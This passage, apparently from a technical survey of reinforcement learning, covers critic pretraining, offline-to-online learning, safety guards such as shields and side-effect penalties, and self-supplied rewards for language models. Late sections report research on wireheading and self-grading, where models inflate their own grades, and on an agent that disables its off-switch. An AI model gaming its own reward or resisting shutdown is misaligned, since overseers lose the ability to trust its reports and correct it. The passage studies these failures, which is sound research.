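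The table has no run that removes only the pretraining, but *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported one a month later. Its full method, which made several other changes to PPO, scored 60 on the 2024 AIME problems. Without critic pretraining it scored 11, and the answers collapsed as they did with plain PPO, which scored 5. Without separate values of λ it scored 33. Removing any one of the other five changes lowered the score by 5 to 15 points, so pretraining the critic mattered most, although it took only 50 steps. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, and none crashed.

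Researchers still use this procedure. In *VASPO* (2026), for example, the initial policy generates eight answers to each problem, and the critic trains on them twice before reinforcement learning starts.

### Which answers the critic should learn from

A critic trained only on the initial policy's answers gets few examples of long answers that are correct. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined answers of more than 24,000 tokens from a 35-billion-parameter model. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's long answers were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. Such a critic would probably learn to associate length with failure, even as the policy was learning to use long answers well.

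Shen and colleagues pretrained a critic on answers from policies of different strengths. Early in training, it predicted rewards better than a critic pretrained only on the initial policy's answers. The mixed data could in theory have made it less accurate at first, because a value function describes a single policy. The gap narrowed as the second critic learned from new answers. After 1,600 steps, the models trained with the first and second critics averaged 80.78 and 79.86 on seven tests.

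The first critic had also trained on five times as many answers and nearly ten times as many tokens, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra data. Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat runs with different random seeds, so a difference of 0.92 is hard to interpret.

They also found a problem in how the critic starts learning. Developers usually build a critic from a language model by adding a value head, a small new layer that turns the model's internal numbers into a single estimate. Here the head had 2,048 parameters and, in the first ten updates, supplied more than 99% of the squared gradient norm, a measure of the size of the proposed change to the whole network.

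This matters because developers usually clip gradients, scaling down the whole gradient if its norm exceeds a limit. Suppose the head's gradient has a norm of 10 and the rest of the network's has a norm of 1. Their combined norm is √(100 + 1), or about 10.05. With a limit of 1, clipping divides everything by about 10, so the rest of the network gets only about a tenth of its intended update, whereas with a limit of 10 it gets almost the full update.

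Raising the clipping limit from 1 to 10 cut the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the critic's final error was the same. Starting the head with smaller random weights made more difference. When Shen and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of these weights from 0.01 to about 0.0005, the average loss over the first 20 updates fell from 0.72 to 0.45. Rewards were 1 or −1 and the loss was half the squared error, so a critic that always predicted 0 would have had a loss of 0.5. The critic with the larger weights was therefore worse at first than one that always predicted 0. Starting all the head's weights at zero gave a loss of 0.47, almost as good as the best setting.

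### When a constant is enough

In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) directly tested constant initial value estimates. They trained an agent with 7 billion parameters to carry out tasks on Android phones, such as setting an alarm. Its returns were always between 0 and 1. When the critic started with random weights and the policy began learning at once, the policy collapsed immediately.

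A randomly initialized critic can produce estimates well outside the possible range. If it estimates 3 just before the agent succeeds and receives a reward of 1, the final error is 1 − 3 = −2, and PPO discourages the successful action. Training the critic for 30 steps with the policy fixed prevented the collapse.

A much simpler change also prevented collapse, without any warm-up. Beechey and colleagues set the critic's output bias to 0.1 and removed the random variation, so every estimate started at 0.1. At first, the errors between tokens were therefore zero, and the final error had the right sign: 0.9 after a success and −0.1 after a failure. The agent also learned faster because its policy could start improving immediately.

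The constant still has to suit the task. In the 1,000-token example, if the constant were 0.1, stopping early would have an average advantage of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and continuing would have almost none, so the answers could still get shorter. A constant of 0.5 would discourage stopping. Beechey and colleagues also recommend a warm-up in case the constant is wrong.

They found that a simple assumption also helped when something outside the agent's control, such as a system crash, cut a task short. Treating the remaining value as zero led to faster learning and more successes than using the critic's estimate.

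### From stored data to live learning

A robot's critic can learn from records of earlier trips before the robot acts for itself. During this offline training, the robot can't check whether an estimate is too high by trying the action. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a learned form of pessimistic initialisation, therefore adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for actions the new policy would choose and raises those for actions in the records.

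Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that CQL's estimates could fall far below the true returns, and that agents then lost much of their skill when live learning began. To see why, suppose conservative training has left the delivery robot with an estimate of −5 for the park, which is worth 2, and −8 for the road, which is worth 1. The robot correctly prefers the park. It then takes the road at random and receives 1. With a step size of 0.5, the road's estimate rises to −3.5, so the robot now prefers the road. Once that estimate has climbed close to 1, the robot needs three chance visits to the park, which raise the park's estimate to −1.5, 0.25 and 1.125, before it prefers the park again.

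Nakamoto and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated robot arm. Performance dropped when live learning began and recovered as the estimates rose to the true range.

Their method, Cal-QL, keeps the estimates from falling too far. It compares them with V_ref(s), the value of a reference policy, which is usually whatever policy produced the records. The agent can take this value from the returns in the records, without bootstrapping. Only one term of the penalty changes:

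CQL: average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions − average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions

Cal-QL: average of max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s)) over the policy's actions − average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions

Once an estimate is below V_ref, reducing it further doesn't reduce the first term, so the penalty no longer lowers it. If the recorded trips earned 1.5 on average, the robot might start with estimates of 1.8 for the park and 1.5 for the road. A trip by road would lower the road's estimate to 1.25, and the robot would keep choosing the park.

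The same limit applies to dangerous actions that the records don't contain. Cal-QL's penalty would stop lowering the frozen pond's estimate at 1.5, only slightly below the park's. A calibrated start helps the robot retain what it has learned, but doesn't prevent it from going onto the ice.

On 11 simulated robot tasks, live learning raised Cal-QL's average score from 44 to 90 out of 100, and CQL's from 42 to 71. The difference was largest in a task where a robot hand turns a pen, for which the records covered only a narrow range of behaviour. CQL's score on that task fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. In a maze task with varied records, the two methods did about equally well.

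Cal-QL also did better in a later comparison, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025). Live learning with two other methods made the starting policy worse in most environments, while Cal-QL improved it more often. In one task, an agent using one of the other methods got much worse at first, but was above its starting level after a million steps.

### When the stored data is no longer available

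Cal-QL normally keeps mixing the old records into its live training, but an agent may no longer have them. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) replaces them with 5,000 steps of new experience, which the pretrained policy collects before learning resumes. Without this warm-up, results in three environments were worse or much more variable, and value estimates in one of them spiralled downwards.

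In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) found that such a warm-up did not reliably prevent an early collapse. Neither did changing the strength of Cal-QL's penalty, although that helped in two maze tasks. Penalising the critic for moving away from its pretrained estimates made it change more slowly, but performance still collapsed.

Their own method restrains the policy instead. The actor maximises its estimated value minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its action probabilities have moved from those of the pretrained policy. With the estimates held fixed, the best policy is

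π(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Suppose the old policy takes the park 90% of the time and the road 10%, and the critic wrongly estimates the road's value as 1 higher than the park's. The new policy takes the road about 15% of the time with β = 2 and about 94% of the time with β = 0.2. Cho and colleagues start with a larger β to limit the damage from such errors, then reduce it steadily to zero so that the agent can improve on its old behaviour.

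Across six tasks, this method had the highest average final success rate and much smaller early drops. It helps little when the old policy almost always fails, because there is nothing worth preserving. In a larger maze, where rewards were hard to find, the agent finished below its starting level.

Some agents also lose their old behaviour because they contain a model that imitates the recorded actions and keep training it during live learning. Once the records are gone, this model learns only from the agent's own recent and limited experience. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that this quickly erased the pretrained behaviour and made the agent's actions less varied, so the critic had less to learn from. Freezing the imitation model substantially improved results for three algorithms across seven groups of tasks.

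### What to measure before learning starts

Developers can test a critic on new answers from the policy that is about to learn. A common measure is explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G)

where G is the actual return and V is the critic's estimate. A perfect critic scores 1 and a constant scores 0. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, prove under simple assumptions that a critic makes the advantages less noisy than a plain average does only if its explained variance is above zero.

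While a language model learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps and the model made little progress. Training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand made learning faster and steadier, as did using the average return in place of the critic for the first 50 steps. The paper's final method checks explained variance throughout training and uses the average return whenever explained variance isn't positive. It solved 60.4% of the puzzles, compared with 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO.

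Explained variance can still hide a serious error. Suppose four answers receive returns of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and five critics make these predictions:

| Predictions | Average prediction minus average return | Explained variance | Correct answers ranked above wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 5.8, 5.6, 5.4, 5.2 | 5 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 4, 3, −2, −3 | 0 | −25 | 100% |
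| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50%, counting ties as half |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0% |

The second critic is always 5 too high, so the end of every answer would look like a mistake. Explained variance doesn't show this error because it ignores constant errors. The third critic ranks the answers perfectly but exaggerates the differences between them. Developers therefore need all three measures. The ranking measure is called AUC, and *Limite 1B* (2026) reports it alongside explained variance and the critic's loss on training and validation data.

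Averages over whole answers can also hide errors that depend on position. If the critic is accurate, the average advantage for the policy's own tokens should be close to zero at every position. Yuan and colleagues found the reward-model problem by plotting advantages against position, and developers can make the same plot before the policy's first update. They can compare the estimates of a critic trained on stored data with the recorded returns for each state.

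Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that learning will go well. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to use a computer terminal and warn in *T1* that a well-calibrated critic doesn't guarantee a better policy. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures to growing errors on the stored data and diverging estimates. But Cho and colleagues tried three other measures based on the critic's estimates, and none reliably predicted a collapse. Two of them also require the critic from the end of training, so nobody could use them in advance.

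Developers therefore also need to measure behaviour. Before live learning, they can compare the pretrained policy's performance with that of the behaviour in the stored data, as *The Three Regimes* recommends, to see which is more worth preserving. They can then run a trial in simulation and measure the early drop in success rate, which Cho and colleagues define as the starting rate minus the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps.

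*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a median recovery time of 12,000 steps over 24 runs, with every run recovering within 38,000. The paper still recommends delaying aggressive updates or keeping the old policy as a fallback, because a real robot could do damage before it recovered.

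## Guards that do not rely on the agent's own estimates

A fallback policy helps only if something switches to it before the damage happens. The agent's own value estimates are a poor trigger because an error that makes a dangerous action look good also prevents the switch. Suppose the delivery robot falls back whenever its chosen action has an estimated value below zero. If its features merge icy and clear bridges, crossing has an estimate of 4.5 in both cases, so the robot never falls back on an icy day. If its estimates start at an optimistic 10, it also won't fall back before its first trip across the frozen pond.

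More reliable guards take at least one input from a source other than the agent's own estimates. This input may be a separate failure signal, a separate model of the hazards, a policy that people already trust, or a comparison with doing nothing. Some of these guards still use parts of the agent's own learning, so the agent's features can reintroduce errors.

### Putting a price on failure

In constrained learning, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward. It tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. A common method multiplies the cost by an adjustable price λ:

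objective = reward − λ × cost

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − limit))

where η is a step size. Suppose crossing the bridge earns 10, going round earns 2, and the reward ignores falls. A separate sensor gives a cost of 1 for each fall, and the limit is one fall per 100 trips. A robot that always crosses falls on 5% of its trips, so λ rises by an average of 0.04η per trip. Going round becomes the better choice once 0.05λ exceeds 8, which means a λ above 160. With η = 10, that takes about 400 trips, and the robot falls about 20 times on the way.

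Such methods often work well in practice, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can't guarantee safety at any particular time.

This guard still detects falls when features are merged, because the sensor counts them directly. But merging reduces the reward the robot can earn while staying within the limit. A robot that can't detect ice can cross on only one trip in five without exceeding the limit, so it earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per trip instead of 9.6.

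### Overestimating the chance of failure

A safety critic forecasts failures, so the agent can reject an action before taking it. The forecast is a general value function with the failure signal as its cumulant. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains the critic to overestimate risk by reversing the penalty in conservative Q-learning. Training then raises the forecasts for the current policy's actions and lowers them for recorded actions.

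Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks whether the forecast is below a threshold. If it isn't, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If nothing passes, it takes the least risky action it has found. The threshold depends on recent experience:

threshold = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the highest acceptable failure rate per episode. With χ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and a recent rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 0.03, the threshold is negative and no action can pass.

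Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how far each update can move the policy, and prove that with high probability the new policy satisfies

failure rate ≤ χ + sampling error − o/(1 − γ) + γe√(2d)/(1 − γ)²

Here o is the critic's average overestimate, d is the limit on how far the policy can move, and e measures how much the new policy can change the risk in any one state. With γ = 0.99 and both d and e at 0.01, the last term is 14, which is useless as a limit on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. The critic would have to overestimate by about 0.14 on average to cancel this term.

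In experiments on five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and earned similar or higher rewards. Stricter limits slowed learning. Even with the limit χ set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, because the critic had to learn from failures what to avoid.

A safety critic that uses the agent's features can fail if those features don't distinguish icy days from clear ones. If the robot has always crossed the bridge and still does, the two halves of the penalty cancel, and the critic learns the overall failure rate of 5% for both. A 1% threshold would then block every crossing, and a 10% threshold would allow them all. The critic therefore needs the raw observations, as the steps-to-cost model did.

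### Blocking actions with a separate model

A shield is a program that checks the agent's choices against a model of the hazards and blocks the unsafe ones. Most shields require exact knowledge of how likely each action is to cause harm. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead build theirs from samples, which can come from earlier records or a simulator.

Designers first choose a safety abstraction, a small set of states that keeps only what matters for the hazard, such as the robot's location and the temperature. For each action in each of these states, the method uses the samples to calculate a range that very probably contains the true chance of each outcome. The shield then assumes the worst chances within those ranges. If n trial crossings produced no falls, the highest plausible chance of a fall is

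1 − (τ/2)^(1/n)

where τ is the accepted chance that the range is wrong. The shield also keeps a budget of how much risk the agent may still take. Suppose the budget is 1%, τ is 0.05 and going round is completely safe:

| Trial crossings without a fall | Highest plausible chance of a fall | How often the robot may cross |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 3% of the time |
| 100 | 3.6% | 28% of the time |
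| 1,000 | 0.37% | Always |

A real shield needs more samples than this, because all its ranges have to be right at once.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, any policy the agent learns with the shield in place stays within the failure limit from the first step. Under further assumptions, once the shield has enough data, it also blocks little more than necessary. The method can't rule out an outcome just because it has never occurred, so people must specify either which outcomes are possible or a minimum probability for any possible outcome.

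The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit. Where the method could build a shield, the agents met the limit, and with more samples their rewards approached those of agents with an exact model. Agents whose shield used the most likely probabilities and ignored the uncertainty often earned higher rewards but frequently broke the limit. Each safety measurement covered only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, so it could have missed rare failures.

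The agent can rebuild its features repeatedly without affecting the shield, which doesn't use them. But the abstraction has to be right. If it omits temperature and all the samples come from summer, the shield will allow crossings in winter.

### A trusted planner and a risk check

The second half of Geramifard's thesis pairs a learning agent with a trusted planner. At every step the planner proposes an action. The probability that the learner can suggest a replacement is the number of times the agent has followed the planner in that situation divided by a constant K, up to a maximum of 1. With K = 20, this probability is 25% after the agent has followed the planner five times. The agent takes the learner's action only if it passes a risk check, and otherwise takes the planner's.

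The first versions checked whether a drone would still have enough fuel to return to base. A later version simulates the drone taking the proposed action and then following the planner. Geramifard ran five simulations per check and accepted an action if fewer than 20% of them, meaning none, ended in a forbidden state. An action with a true risk of 20% would pass this test about a third of the time.

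He tested this on two simulated drones with limited fuel, whose moves failed 5% of the time:

| Method | Chance of a crash | Performance compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa alone | Over 80% | About 50% |
| Bold planner | 25% | Over 80% |
| Cautious planner | Rare crashes | Slightly below the bold planner |
| Sarsa with planner, check and a model that it updates | About 20% | Nearly 90% |

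The combination was far safer than Sarsa alone but much more dangerous than the cautious planner. The designers had allowed a 20% risk, and the agent took nearly that much.

A wrong model can also make the check too strict. In one of Geramifard's grid worlds, wind blows only in some cells, but the model has wind in every cell, so the check keeps rejecting the best route, which passes close to a danger zone. He suggests switching the check off in situations the agent knows well, which would let it find the best route but also remove the protection.

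Geramifard never combined this system with iFDD. He explains that it isn't obvious how to count visits when situations vary continuously. Counting visits by feature instead would have the same weakness as OPIQ's counts, which treat merged states as equally familiar.

### Keeping to old behaviour where data are few

Safe policy improvement uses records of a baseline policy already in use to look for a better one without collecting more data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) does this with a count threshold. If the records contain too few examples of an action in some state, the new policy takes that action there with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.

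Suppose the baseline takes a road 80% of the time and a shortcut 20%. The records contain 40 trips by road, which is worth 2, and the threshold is 10. The new policy would take the shortcut this often:

| Trips by shortcut | Its estimated value | Greedy policy | Laroche and colleagues' method | Their variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | −5 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 12 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
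| 12 | −5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the threshold stops the robot from trusting three lucky trips. In the second, the robot keeps using a shortcut that looks bad, because three trips are also too few to show that it is bad. The variant may reduce the use of a rarely tried action but never increase it. It has no guarantee, although Laroche and colleagues found it even safer in their experiments.

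Their main method does have a guarantee: with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges the bound to give the threshold this needs:

N = 32V²/(z²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/p)

V is the largest possible value, z is the acceptable loss, p is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the single choice between road and shortcut, with γ = 0, V = 10, z = 1 and p = 0.05, the threshold is about 16,000 trips. With ten states and γ = 0.9, it is about 4.4 million. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10 in its experiments because that offered the best compromise, but the proof doesn't cover a threshold that low.

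The guarantee also assumes that the counts refer to real states. Suppose the shortcut is the bridge, and the robot's features merge icy and clear days. There is a 54% chance that its 12 recorded crossings were all on clear days. If they were, crossing looks excellent, and because the count passes the threshold, the new policy always crosses.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) analyses this problem for agents that learn their features and policy together. In its example, the agent merges a common state with a rare one because they have almost the same value under its current behaviour. It then discovers an action that earns 2 in the common state, not knowing that the same action loses 20 in the rare one. If the rare state occurs a tenth of the time, always taking the new action yields 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 on average, which is worse than before.

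Their remedy has two parts. Each update can change the probability of an action only by a limited factor, which for their guarantee must be below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, an action that the agent takes 10% of the time can rise to only about 10.1% in one update. The agent also learns to predict rewards and next states from its features, which pushes it to separate states that lead to different results. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

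real improvement ≥ improvement predicted by the learned model − an error term

and the error term shrinks as the predictions get better. The practical algorithm discourages larger changes to the policy without strictly forbidding them.

In a small maze built like the example, PPO merged the two critical cells and reached a return of about 4.8, while Deep SPI separated them and reached about 8. Deep SPI also scored better overall than PPO on 57 Atari games with added randomness, so the guard didn't reduce performance in these tests. The experiments did not measure harm. The prediction errors are averages over the states the current policy visits, so a mistake about a very rare state hardly affects them.

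### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

All of these guards need someone to name the harm or supply a policy that already avoids it. Nobody would think to list every flowerbed. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use the formula

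R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The sum runs over n auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i after the action.

Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to see as much red as possible, and the flowers are red. The goal is worth 8 if the robot does nothing, 7.9 if it takes the path, and 3 if it tramples the flowers. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 for the path and 2.5 for the flowerbed. The robot will walk through the flowers only if that earns at least 2.45 more reward than taking the path.

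The formula penalises gains as well as losses. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced the method, explains why using the example of an agent that is about to be switched off. Preventing the shutdown would make the agent better able to pursue every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

### Side effects in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a game for measuring side effects. The game runs on a grid of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so a small disturbance can spread in complicated ways. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which are fragile. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells differ from what they would have been without the agent.

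Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli didn't choose an auxiliary goal by hand. Their agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. An encoder, a neural network that compresses an image, learned to reduce each observation to a single number from which another network could roughly reconstruct it. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning the corresponding Q-values, which then stayed fixed while it learned the main task with the penalty. These are the results compared with plain PPO:

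| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

In a later set of runs on the first task, the agent earned 98% as much reward as PPO with just over half the side effects, so the benefit varies considerably. A simpler penalty for any change from the starting state often prevented more side effects in the three tasks without random growth, but it usually reduced the reward. With random growth, the agent with this simpler penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

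Turner and colleagues suspect that the single auxiliary goal worked because destroying things makes many different goals harder at once. A robot that breaks its arm can no longer paint, cook or collect cans, so a penalty based on any one of these goals would discourage the damage. The 2019 experiments support this idea, since five randomly generated goals were enough in a small grid world. But four or eight goals did surprisingly badly in SafeLife. Encoders that produced more than one number usually did worse too, presumably because the agent learned the resulting Q-values less accurately.

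An auxiliary goal that nobody chose can also miss the harm completely. If the robot never reached the flowerbed during random exploration, the encoder had no data on flowers to learn from. The penalty can miss harm to a bystander too, because that harm may leave the robot's own options unchanged. Since the penalty depends on learned estimates, it is zero if their features don't distinguish trampled flowers from intact ones, because both Q-values are then the same. In SafeLife, a separate, frozen network held the auxiliary values, so later changes to the agent's features couldn't remove the penalty, but that network could have been wrong from the start. AUP doesn't prevent accidents during training either.

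### Choosing what to compare with

Comparing each action with one step of inaction can miss delayed effects. In one 2019 test, the agent had two steps to disable its off-switch before it was shut down. With γ = 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it stayed on, disabling the switch at once was worth 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it was worth 249, so the penalty was based on a difference of 1 instead of 250, and the agent disabled the switch. Simulating several steps of inaction after each choice fixes this, but requires a model of the world.

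*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that even these simulations can fail. A robot must open a door to go to a shop, and wind will break a vase if the door stays open. The robot receives the penalty for opening the door whatever it does next. The vase will then break if the robot does nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. The paper proposes instead comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. But Turner and colleagues had warned that this comparison can make a robot save a vase from the rubbish, collect its reward, and then throw the vase away to cancel the effect.

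Doing nothing isn't always safe. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of a self-driving car that decides the least disruptive action is to let go of the wheel.

### Comparing the guards

These guards fail in different ways, so an agent can use several at once. For example, a shield can cover known hazards while AUP discourages damage that nobody listed.

| Guard | Guarantee | Main requirements | Cost in performance | Can self-chosen features defeat it? |
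|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price on failure | None while the price is still adjusting | A signal for every harm that matters | High if features merge safe and dangerous states | Not if a separate sensor counts the failures |
| Safety critic | A limit on the failure rate, but often a loose one | A failure signal and some failures to learn from | Slower learning under strict limits | Yes, if the critic uses them |
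| Shield | Failures stay within the limit from the start, with chosen confidence | A sound abstraction and enough samples | Low reward while samples are few | No, if people fix the abstraction |
| Planner with risk check | None | A trusted planner and an accurate model | Lost opportunities if the model is too pessimistic | Yes, if they determine the visit counts |
| Safe policy improvement | Little or no loss compared with the baseline, with high probability | A good baseline and correctly counted states | Little improvement where data are few | Yes, by merging states; Deep SPI reduces this risk |
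| AUP | None against side effects | A harmless way to do nothing and accurate auxiliary values | Between a gain and a moderate loss in SafeLife | Yes, if the auxiliary values use them |

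## What happens when the agent supplies its own reward

The safeguards in the last section all depend on an external reward to define success, and an agent that supplies its own reward no longer has that outside reference. The agent with the faulty door switch in the first section could not discover its error from experience, and an agent that supplies its own reward also controls the equivalent of that switch.

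Most of the evidence comes from language models. Researchers can ask a model to judge its own answers to mathematics problems, then compare those judgements with the known answers.

### Why a top grade beats honest work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2026), Africa and Ting work out when an agent gets more reward from wireheading than from honest work. In their model, rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent can always take an action, such as giving itself the top grade, that guarantees a reward of 1. Honest work yields at most r on average, where r is less than 1.

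An agent that takes the top grade at every step collects the largest total possible:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that works honestly for one step, and then does as well as it can, collects at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

Subtracting the second total from the first leaves 1 − r. For example, with γ = 0.9 and r = 0.6, the totals are 10 and 9.6, so the top grade is better by at least 0.4. The discount factor cancels out, so making the agent more patient doesn't help. Better work narrows the gap but closes it only if the work is perfect.

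An agent that would never rewrite its goal might still give itself the maximum reward, because doing so leaves the goal unchanged. Pretraining the critic wouldn't prevent this, since a better critic would only predict the inflated rewards more accurately.

The proof describes an agent that already behaves optimally. A real model might never discover the trick, so Africa and Ting also ran an experiment. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples of each task, under three conditions:

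| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so only the effect of the grade on the reward differed.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition reached about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy here means overlap with a reference summary, which is low even for many good summaries. Accuracy in the Control condition was only about 0.20.

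Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition, where the grade set the reward, and 0.55 in the Honest condition, where it didn't. The models overrated their summaries even when this couldn't raise their reward, and control of the reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic, where right and wrong are clearer than in summarisation.

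Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may pursue good work and high grades together. But the grade was the whole reward, so the training did not favour correct answers, and Mistral's accuracy may have been left over from earlier training.

### Rewards from agreement and confidence

Most methods for training without true answers compute the reward from how well the model's answers agree with each other or how confident the model is, rather than using a grade the model gives itself.

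With majority voting, the model answers the same problem several times. The most common answer counts as correct, and every response that gives it receives a reward of 1. Suppose the true answer is 12 and the model answers eight times. The advantages below are each reward minus the group's average, as in GRPO but without its final rescaling:

| Answer | Times given | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | True reward | True advantage |
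|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.375 |

The vote makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely, so 15 will probably win the next vote by more.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate where this leads. Let p be the probability of the winning answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. If training fully optimised the policy for one vote, the new probability would be

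p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and then 95%. In practice, each update goes only part of the way. He et al. prove that if the same answer keeps winning and its probability keeps rising, the model ends up giving that answer every time, even if it is wrong. Later rewards can correct an initial value estimate, but here the initial guess determines those rewards.

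Confidence rewards use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes. One version multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in a response. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.60 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.006, so the model can raise its reward by writing shorter responses.

Averaging the log probabilities removes this penalty on length but creates another loophole. The 100-token response now scores −0.051. If the model adds 100 tokens of repetition, each with a probability of 0.999, the score improves to −0.026.

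Other versions use the probabilities of all the possible next tokens. Token-level entropy rewards a model for having little uncertainty about the next token. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from equal, and probability disparity measures the gap between the two most likely tokens.

### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority voting did as well as training with true answers on three competition tests, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. The researchers tried five self-supplied rewards with many settings, and nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

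The rewards failed in the ways their formulas suggest. The reward that multiplied probabilities led to very short answers, and the two entropy-based rewards led to repetition. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly.

To see whether training corrected mistakes, He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

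The starting model matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems. Using self-certainty as the reward led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining and improved in both mathematics and science. The more general Qwen2.5-3B improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

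Majority voting is hard to use for programming, because two correct programs can look completely different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore tested four confidence rewards. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems and measured the percentage of test programs that were correct:

| Reward | Highest score | Score at the end of the run |
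|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% around step 50 | 9.3% at step 200 |
| Token-level entropy | 16.6% around step 30 | 13.9% at step 160 |
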